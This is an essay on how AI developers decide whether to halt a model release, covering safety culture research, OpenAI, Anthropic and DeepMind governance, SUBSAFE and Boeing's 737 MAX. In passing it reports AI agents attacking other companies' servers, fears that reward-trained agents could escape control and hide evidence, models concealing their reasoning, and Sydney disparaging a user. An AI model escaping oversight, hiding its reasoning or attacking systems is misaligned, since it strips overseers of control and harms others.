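Even if managers back people nine times out of ten, the engineer will keep quiet about any problem with less than a 50 per cent chance of being real. In the earlier example of an alarm that was probably false, the testers' objection had a 9.5 per cent chance of being right, so an engineer with a 99 per cent chance of being backed would be barely willing to act on it. The company was better off waiting whenever the chance of a flaw was above 2 per cent, but to make her stop the launch at 2 per cent, it would have to back her 99.8 per cent of the time.

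Whether someone stops a release depends on the backing she expects. A single story about a colleague who held up a launch and then missed a promotion might lower her estimate of the chance of being backed from 99 to 90 per cent, and so raise the certainty she needs before stopping a release from 9 to 50 per cent.

A company can get the same improvement by reducing the penalty for a false alarm. If an engineer's penalty were 1 instead of 10, a 90 per cent chance of backing would be enough for her to act when she was only 9 per cent sure of a flaw. Toyota's cord works partly this way. Holding people responsible for silence also helps, though less than one might expect. If the penalty for letting a real flaw through were 4, an engineer with no backing would still have to be 67 per cent sure before acting.

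The numbers are invented, and people don't calculate like this in meetings. But Amy Edmondson's research supports the idea that how people expect their colleagues to react affects what they report. She studies psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that members will not be punished for speaking up. In the 1990s she compared eight hospital units and expected the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors, but they recorded more. Nurses in those units seemed more willing to report and discuss their mistakes, while staff elsewhere hid theirs. In her study of 51 teams at an office-furniture company, published in 1999, teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their errors, and observers judged that the teams that did more of this learning performed better.

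Amy Edmondson's 2007 study with James Detert bears more directly on release decisions. They interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company, and about half said they did not feel safe speaking up. Many based this on stories about colleagues who had said the wrong thing and were suddenly gone, rather than on their own experience.

Eight hospital units are a small sample, and the study of 51 teams shows only that psychological safety and learning are correlated. A team that is already doing well may find it easier to be frank. Effective authority also requires that people's concerns affect the decision, and psychological safety only helps people raise them. Testers told OpenAI that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway.

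### Who decides at OpenAI

Many AI developers have published conditions under which they would halt, but somebody has to declare that a condition has been met. Meta promises in its framework, which METR quotes, that "we will stop development" if the company cannot mitigate a critical risk. An engineer who reads that sentence still has to find out who at Meta makes the decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to send the test results for every model within its scope to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. The group judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend the launch, ask for more tests or recommend stronger protections, and is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

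OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the release decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, because the framework expressly denies the group the ability to "filibuster". An adviser who objects too often can therefore be overruled and lose their place in the group.

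OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it formally committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations (Fortune, 2025). Delaware's attorney general also recorded that the committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

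The committee has the formal power to stop a release, and it reviews some launches. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. But when the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

A veto is also of little use to people who don't hear about the launch in time. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it is released to customers. The company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The 2025 framework required the advisory group to review every deployment in scope, though reviewing an individual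 decision was already optional for the board committee. The November wording may just be loose, but a manager with a launch deadline could take it to mean that the advisory group's review is now optional too.

The framework covers releases that could plausibly reach a new threshold for dangerous capabilities. The GPT-4o update that flattered users probably fell outside it. If so, nobody had to bring the testers' unease to the advisory group.

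Ordinary employees can report suspected breaches of the framework, and the company promises to investigate them. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. But the framework gives them no right to hold a launch during an investigation.

These rules may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and Europe, still refers readers to the 2025 document for deployment decisions. But OpenAI was revising that document by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would make the evidence compulsory at an earlier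 stage, but someone would still need the power to reject it.

The advisory group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive who oversees its safety policy. Under the version in force until February 2026, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. They had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need either body's approval. Staff could report possible breaches anonymously.

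The Trust's power over a launch is indirect. Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that would be a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model. The Trust now also approves the outside experts who review risk. An unfavourable review from them could embarrass Anthropic and might persuade it to wait, but the decision remains with the company.

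Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, when a model reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels", a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The company has assigned such reviews to bodies including its AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg. Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, these reviewers can block a launch by withholding approval. But they work for Google, which has no counterpart to the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust.

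At all three companies, people who answer to the chief executive do most of the checking. Their checks still have some value. OpenAI's leaders held back a model in 2026, so they can evidently stop a release when they are convinced they should. It is much harder to find out what happens when someone else thinks a release should be stopped and the leaders disagree.

### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He will be only a non-voting observer on the OpenAI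 company's board, according to the Foundation's announcement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining that board too.

Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for becoming a director in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He sees a meaningful risk that people will catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. They imply that the annual risk rises to an average of about 6 per cent in the second and third years.

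Christiano's argument is partly about how fast AI could advance. OpenAI has predicted that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their successors. He believes that within six months of full automation, the field might make more progress in algorithms than it has in nearly a decade. He also worries that training agents to maximize reward could give them a motive to escape human control and hide the evidence, and recent incidents suggest to him that this risk is no longer just theoretical.

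Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". Developers acting alone could improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about the risks, but he thinks reaching an acceptable level would require national and international coordination. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

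Christiano understands the technical evidence and has publicly called the current level of risk unacceptable. Now that he has joined the committee, executives will probably find it harder to get a weak safety argument past it. But he is only one member, and the committee has no more power than it had before.

He asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee's work is hard to judge that way. If it stops no launches while he serves, he may have been satisfied by the evidence, or his colleagues may have outvoted him. The veto may also have worked without being used, if executives strengthened the safeguards beforehand because they expected him to object.

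### One veto or a thousand

A company can give the power to stop a release to one expert body or to everyone who works there. An expert body can examine all the evidence, including results too dangerous to circulate, and hold every launch to the same standard. But it depends on what others report to it. An engineer who saw a model give real help in two trials out of fifty may be four levels of management below it, and each level may shorten her report. An executive who wants a launch also needs to persuade, replace or avoid only a few people. Microsoft, for example, tested an early version of GPT-4 without waiting for its review board.

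Giving everyone the right to stop a release makes use of what engineers know, but it also means that any one person's mistake can stop a sound release. If each of a company's 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly stopping any given sound release, and they err independently, about 63 per cent of sound releases will be stopped. When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the most extreme judgement tends to decide for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

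Requiring two people to object would reduce the share of wrongly stopped releases to about 26 per cent. But the engineer would then have to find an ally, which is hard in a company where each person with doubts believes they are the only one.

Unnecessary stops can also do harm. The release may contain a security fix that customers need, just as aborting a landing may put an aircraft in more danger than landing would have. An employee might use the right to stop a release to win an argument about strategy. After a year of unnecessary stops, colleagues may be weary of the next one and look for a way around it.

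Most of these drawbacks depend on how long a stop lasts. If 1,000 employees each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, a sound release will have one false alarm on average. If each false alarm delays the release by three weeks, the company will soon abolish the right to stop it. If each delays it by one day while a reviewer from outside the launch team examines the concern, the average delay is about a day per release. That is reasonable for a major model, but probably not for a service that releases new code every hour.

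A developer could let anyone who works on a model hold its release for a day. An expert body would have to answer the concern in writing within that day, and could extend the hold. Only a named person outside the product team could restart the launch. A mistaken hold would do less harm if it was short, so employees would need less certainty to act. A day would not be enough for a flaw that takes a month to understand, and the expert body would still need a veto that the chief executive could not override. OpenAI's board committee formally has such a veto, but the company's framework has no equivalent of the one-day hold.

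Before long, somebody would use the hold and turn out to be wrong. Whatever the policy promised, her colleagues would have more reason to use it themselves if her manager thanked her in front of the team, and less if she were left off the next project.

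## How a safety culture is passed on and lost

A company passes on its culture through many lessons, including how a manager reacts to a mistaken hold on a launch. Schein (1990), in *Organizational Culture*, described culture as what a group learns while it solves its problems. Once an assumption has worked well enough to seem valid, members teach it to newcomers as the correct way to see things. Bad assumptions spread the same way. If a company has skipped its last round of tests six times without trouble, a new engineer will soon learn to treat that round as optional.

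Schein later listed six "primary embedding mechanisms", the things leaders do that teach staff what to take for granted. The list appears in *Embedding Mechanisms*, and the examples here apply it to a release.

| What leaders do | Staff learn that safety can delay a launch | Staff learn that the date comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about and measure things | The chief executive opens launch meetings by asking which tests are unfinished | She opens them by asking whether the date still holds |
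| React to a crisis | After a bad update, she asks what the testers had noticed | She asks who told the press |
| Allocate money and equipment | The safety team gets the computing power she promised it | The product team gets it first, "just this once" |
| Set an example and coach | A senior researcher delays his own model to repeat a test | He tells a newcomer which tests nobody minds skipping |
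| Give rewards and status | The engineer who held a launch leads the next project | The bonus goes to whoever shipped most |
| Hire, promote and dismiss | A manager who missed a date for a good reason gets promoted | Managers who miss dates are gone within a year |

Schein's secondary mechanisms, which include procedures, rituals, stories and formal statements of values, help only if they are consistent with the primary ones. A "safety first" poster costs almost nothing, whereas a delayed launch costs revenue, so staff reasonably treat the delay as better evidence of what their leaders want. Staff may also attend launch meetings every week but a safety course only once a year.

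Schein recounts that researchers in the 1940s and 1950s saw foremen change a great deal during leadership courses, then return to their old attitudes once they were back at work. Edwin Fleishman's 1953 study at International Harvester, a maker of trucks and farm machinery, found that a foreman's behaviour depended more on the boss he returned to than on the course he had taken.

### What supervisors talk about

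Safe work, like a pilot's go-around, has an immediate drawback and usually no visible benefit. Zohar and Luria (2003) argue in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that people therefore tend to take shortcuts unless someone gives them a more immediate reason to be careful, and that their supervisor is well placed to do so.

Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tested the idea at one company. Researchers interviewed workers at random times about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Each week they told the supervisor and the section manager how often safety had come up, and the manager made clear that safety was a high priority. The share of conversations that mentioned safety rose from 9 per cent to 58 per cent, where it levelled off. In the 18 groups whose supervisors received the figures, minor injuries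 fell significantly and workers rated the safety climate higher, while nothing changed in 18 control groups.

Zohar and Luria then involved senior managers as well, at three companies. At one, an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors, workers filled in short forms about what they had discussed with their supervisor in the previous two hours, while observers recorded safety behaviour such as using spark-free tools and wearing protective gear. For three months, supervisors received their own figures every two weeks, and their managers compared them with one another and set goals. In the refining section, the share of conversations that touched on safety rose from about 35 to 50 per cent during this period, then kept rising after the feedback stopped and levelled off at about 70 per cent. In canning and distribution, it rose from 25 to 40 per cent during the feedback and to 65 per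 cent afterwards. Workers also behaved more safely.

The later rise suggests that managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. But the refinery study compared each section with its own past, so something else at the plant could have contributed. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) used a stronger design, randomly assigning supervisors to receive two feedback sessions or none. Only the groups with feedback improved in safety climate, teamwork and scores from safety experts, who did not know which groups were which. However, workers' reports of their own safe behaviour also changed in the control groups. Zohar (2014) called this "contrary to expectations" and blamed the project's methodology.

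This evidence is good by the standards of culture research, but there is little of it. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, counted only a handful of such experiments, most about supervisors. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on release decisions at an AI developer. The relevant behavior would be harder to observe there, because an observer can see whether a worker is wearing gloves but not whether an engineer took a strange test result seriously.

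The research also suggests that a chief executive's words may have little direct effect. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that a company's overall climate affected safety behaviour only through the climate of each work group, and that groups within one company differed because supervisors had discretion. According to *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, groups tend to agree more about safety when their supervisor's practices are simple and consistent. A manager who welcomes delays in quiet months and resents them before a big launch will probably leave her team divided about what she wants.

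### SUBSAFE

The United States Navy has maintained one safety culture for more than sixty years. On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off Cape Cod with 129 people aboard. The most widely accepted explanation is that a pipe joint burst and sprayed seawater over electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

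The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, Thresher went to sea with around 400 substandard joints.

Within two months of the loss of the submarine Thresher, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and to let the crew surface if it gets in. It covers only the systems that serve those two aims. People who work on these systems take refresher training every year that covers the Thresher accident and recent mistakes, so welders born decades after the accident still learn why the paperwork for a pipe joint matters.

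The Navy reinforces the training by certifying submarines on the same principles. Workers must supply "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. If the record for a joint is missing, the Navy treats the joint as uncertified, however good the welder. The Navy divides authority among a programme manager responsible for cost and schedule, an independent technical authority, and a separate safety and quality office that audits the work. The manager may choose only from solutions that the technical authority considers acceptable. Auditors examine each new submarine before its first sea trials, and anyone who later opens a certified system must document the work and restore the certification.

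Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. It has never lost a certified submarine. At the old rate, it would have lost about twenty since 1963. SUBSAFE can't be credited with all of that difference, since submarines and navigation also improved, and nobody knows for certain why Scorpion sank.

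The culture has needed repair. In the mid-1980s, audits and component failures showed that discipline was slipping. The Navy set up the independent safety office and reviewed the whole programme, work that the loss of Challenger made more urgent.

The culture also failed to reach every supplier. Between 1985 and 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy's submarines. The whole system relied on the evidence she handled, yet nobody caught her for three decades. She told investigators that she had changed some results because she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at minus 100°F (−73°C). Her objection resembles that of the pilots who ignored limits they found unrealistic.

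### Just culture and no-fault reporting

An organisation can learn from mistakes only if people admit them. In 1997 the British psychologist James Reason described a "just culture", in which staff trust that they can report problems but also know what behaviour is unacceptable. The organisation's response to a mistake depends on what someone did and why, rather than on how much damage followed.

Suppose an engineer leaves a network filter off overnight and an AI agent reaches the open internet. If she clicked the wrong setting by accident, her manager should help her and redesign the setting. If she took a shortcut that everyone on the team takes, the manager should coach the team and ask why the shortcut is attractive. If she knew the agent was likely to escape and didn't care, she deserves punishment even if the agent did nothing all night. James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague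 with the same training could have made the same mistake in the same position. If so, punishing her will mainly teach others to hide their mistakes.

No-fault reporting makes part of this bargain explicit in advance. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early on an ambiguous clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, now collects reports of such incidents from across the American industry. NASA runs it, so pilots don't report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules and can punish them. NASA removes pilots' names before sharing their reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally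 waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The hard part of a just culture is deciding which kind of mistake someone made. After a serious incident, managers can easily judge a shortcut reckless even though they tolerated it the week before. Staff therefore need to know who makes that judgement, and to see enough of the reasoning to predict how the next case will be decided.

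### Why AI companies find it harder

In a 2023 paper, the risk researcher David Manheim argued that AI companies would struggle to copy the safety culture of older industries. Most of the risks were rare, lay in the future or fell on people outside the company, so staff had few reminders of them. Checklists and drills, which maintain safety culture in other industries, suit dangers that people already understand. AI companies had taken their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. They disagreed about the risks, did not put safety ahead of profit, and were not hiring people who cared about safety culture.

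His point about missing reminders is now the most dated. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. Whether or not the allegations are true, OpenAI's staff no longer have to imagine a failure. But most of the known harm still fell on other organisations. Unlike a submarine designer, who may have to sail on the first dive, an engineer is in no physical danger when an agent breaks into another company's servers.

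Incidents have also made drills possible. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The exercise prepares staff for similar attacks but is less useful against a failure nobody has seen, which was Manheim's worry about routines.

The evidence about OpenAI's priorities is mixed. The company stopped some of its own work after the attack. But Constantin also describes a letter in which members of Congress, citing The New York Times, say that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Anyone who heard that answer would have learned more about OpenAI's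 priorities from it than from a training course.

Manheim's complaint about hiring now looks too sweeping. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a call to slow the most advanced development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The companies have clearly hired many people who worry about risk, though those people may still disagree about what to do with an odd test result.

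Growth makes agreement harder to pass on. Suppose a company of 1,000 people doubles its staff every year while 15 per cent of existing staff leave. After one year, only 850 of its 2,000 employees were there at the start. After two years, the original staff make up 18 per cent, so more than four in five employees would know about a frightening near miss on the first day only if someone had told them. Schein thought that some organisations with frequent turnover have no overall culture at all. Public evidence on tenure at AI companies is thin, but Gizmodo describes a "revolving door" of researchers and even co-founders moving back and forth between them. Such moves can also spread good habits if the new employer lets people keep them.

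Manheim had some hope for audits, partly because they could make a lack of safety common knowledge. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack largely did this. The Wall Street Journal credits the report with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned within days of reading it.

### The departures of 2024

OpenAI's staff had stories about dismissals and departures well before 2026. In April 2024 the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He had also complained to the board about security, but OpenAI said those concerns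 had not led to his dismissal.

The next month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a joint reply, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, and said the company had raised awareness of AI's risks and was laying the foundations for safe deployment.

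Reporters then found that employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, and dropped the provision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team meant to keep its work true to its founding mission. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the team's leader said its research was "wrapping up".

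People who leave a company over safety may see its faults more clearly than those who stay, or they may just have lost an argument. Either way, their departure changes the culture, because the people who remain and train newcomers are less worried on average.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni worked on detecting models that act against their developers' intentions, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. All three had joined or rejoined OpenAI in 2025 or later.

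The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Current models write out much of their reasoning, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. He discussed a draft with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was also helping METR with its investigation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the draft first.

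On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

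The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons, all orally. They say it told Balesni he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and accused Wang of repeatedly opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They also wrote that Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they said, she told the executive within minutes.

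OpenAI rejects this version. In a statement that Financial Express reproduces, its research leaders said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR that each had broken policy more than once. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

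Wiblin found the reasons weak, and thought they looked like pretexts because three people were given different ones in simultaneous meetings. But an honest search for a single leaker could also turn up three unrelated breaches. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. The Signal messages are missing, so neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they were harmless.

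Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, which written rules applied at the time, or whether colleagues did the same things and kept their jobs. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the evidence confidential, including the researchers' privacy.

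OpenAI's remaining employees have to draw a lesson anyway. They might conclude that they should avoid Signal, say less to METR, stop arguing about model designs, or just take more care with secrets. The company presumably wants them only to take more care with secrets, and perhaps to avoid Signal. But someone who can't tell which act crossed the line may avoid all of them, and the letter warned that everyone was now "guessing where the line is". Misreading Wang's case could be especially harmful. If colleagues believe that she lost her job over a slip she reported herself, the next person to open the wrong email may not report it.

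This can happen even if most employees believe the company. The engineer with a 99 per cent chance of being backed would stop a launch when she was 9 per cent sure of a flaw. Suppose she now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that OpenAI's account is right, in which case her chance of being backed is still 99 per cent. If the account is wrong, she puts that chance at only 50 per cent. Her overall chance of being backed, as she sees it, falls to about 89 per cent, and she must be about 52 per cent sure of a flaw before she will stop the launch.

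The numbers are again invented, and the evidence of a real effect is mostly second-hand. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, though he is also someone they might confide in. OpenAI says it has spirited and highly critical debates about safety every day. Both accounts could be true if people argue freely in meetings but no longer answer questions from METR.

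The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which the company could do without discussing the three cases. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. At least one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule is clear, but an engineer who isn't on the list now knows she can't take a doubt to Apollo without her employer finding out.

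## Releases that went ahead over internal doubts

When employees don't expect support, their doubts about a launch often become public only afterwards, in court papers, newspaper interviews or an official inquiry. Such records exist for four releases, though in one case nearly all the known doubts came from outside the company. The best documented of the four is the release of an airliner.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

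In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing could respond by designing a new aircraft or by putting larger engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. Barkett and colleagues recount that modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and that airlines would avoid costly simulator training if regulators accepted the new aircraft as a variant of the old one. The larger engines changed how the 737 MAX handled when its nose was steeply raised. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

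The first version of MCAS acted only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it rely on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. It did so on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

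In September 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that some of Boeing's staff had known of possible dangers in its MCAS flight-control software. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues by email whether a single failed sensor could make the software misbehave.

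Under the written process, the aviation regulator, the FAA, had to certify the 737 MAX, but it left much of the work to Boeing employees. Each change to MCAS came with an assessment that it was acceptable. Some FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, and their managers overruled them.

The record indicates that several people at Boeing each knew part of the problem, at different times, and that nobody seems to have put the parts together. Barkett and colleagues make a stronger claim than the record supports when they write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode them. Boeing lacked a shared view of how to handle unclear evidence. A ten-second reaction in a simulator was a reason to reopen the assumption of a four-second reaction, but the assumption stayed in the analysis.

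Boeing at first maintained that it had followed its normal design and certification process. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Competition with Airbus and technical error are obvious rival explanations. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds followed accepted industry guidance, and an analyst who trusted it could honestly conclude that pilots would cope with a failed sensor.

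### The 2024 panel report

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management in 2020. The FAA chose a panel of government and industry experts, who examined more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven staff surveys, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. The panel published its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024, seven weeks after part of a 737 MAX's fuselage blew out in flight. It did not investigate that accident or the two earlier 737 MAX crashes.

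The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Since 2019 Boeing had set up a board committee on safety, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports. It had also moved the roughly 1,000 employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf out of the design teams' chain of command. The panel thought this had left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. But some of these engineers said they hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, and managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of furloughs.

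Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager. The panel could not establish whether anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns raised in those conversations. A manager who set someone's pay might also have to investigate that person's report. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that constant changes to training and procedures had left staff confused. One revision of the main safety manual carried only the note "Major Rewrite".

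The panel also found that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonus for 2022. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. The panel asked for figures on whether the reforms to protect the FAA's representatives were working, but Boeing supplied none.

Some of these findings are weaker than others. The panel criticised employees for not recognising terms such as "Flexible Culture", but a mechanic can refuse to sign off a bad repair without knowing the term. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them guarded. Interviews with staff in 2023 could not show what their predecessors had expected while Boeing was designing MCAS. The findings on retaliation are more convincing, because the panel described how it could happen as well as how people felt about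 it.

Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but had more work to do. It had been slow to adopt a formal safety management system, a set of routines for finding and controlling hazards. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from such a system. In a 2015 settlement it promised to introduce one, and the FAA accepted the system for Boeing's airliner business in 2020, after both crashes. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee used the panel's report to argue that Boeing and the FAA needed such systems in practice, not only in name.

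### Microsoft's Bing trial in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process for reviewing powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies' Deployment Safety Board reviewed models that passed agreed capability thresholds "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". That wording leaves unclear whether a limited trial in one country counts as a release.

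Microsoft was testing its Sydney chatbot in India in late 2022. On 23 November, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023, and it disturbed some early users in much the same way. In March, Microsoft disclosed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

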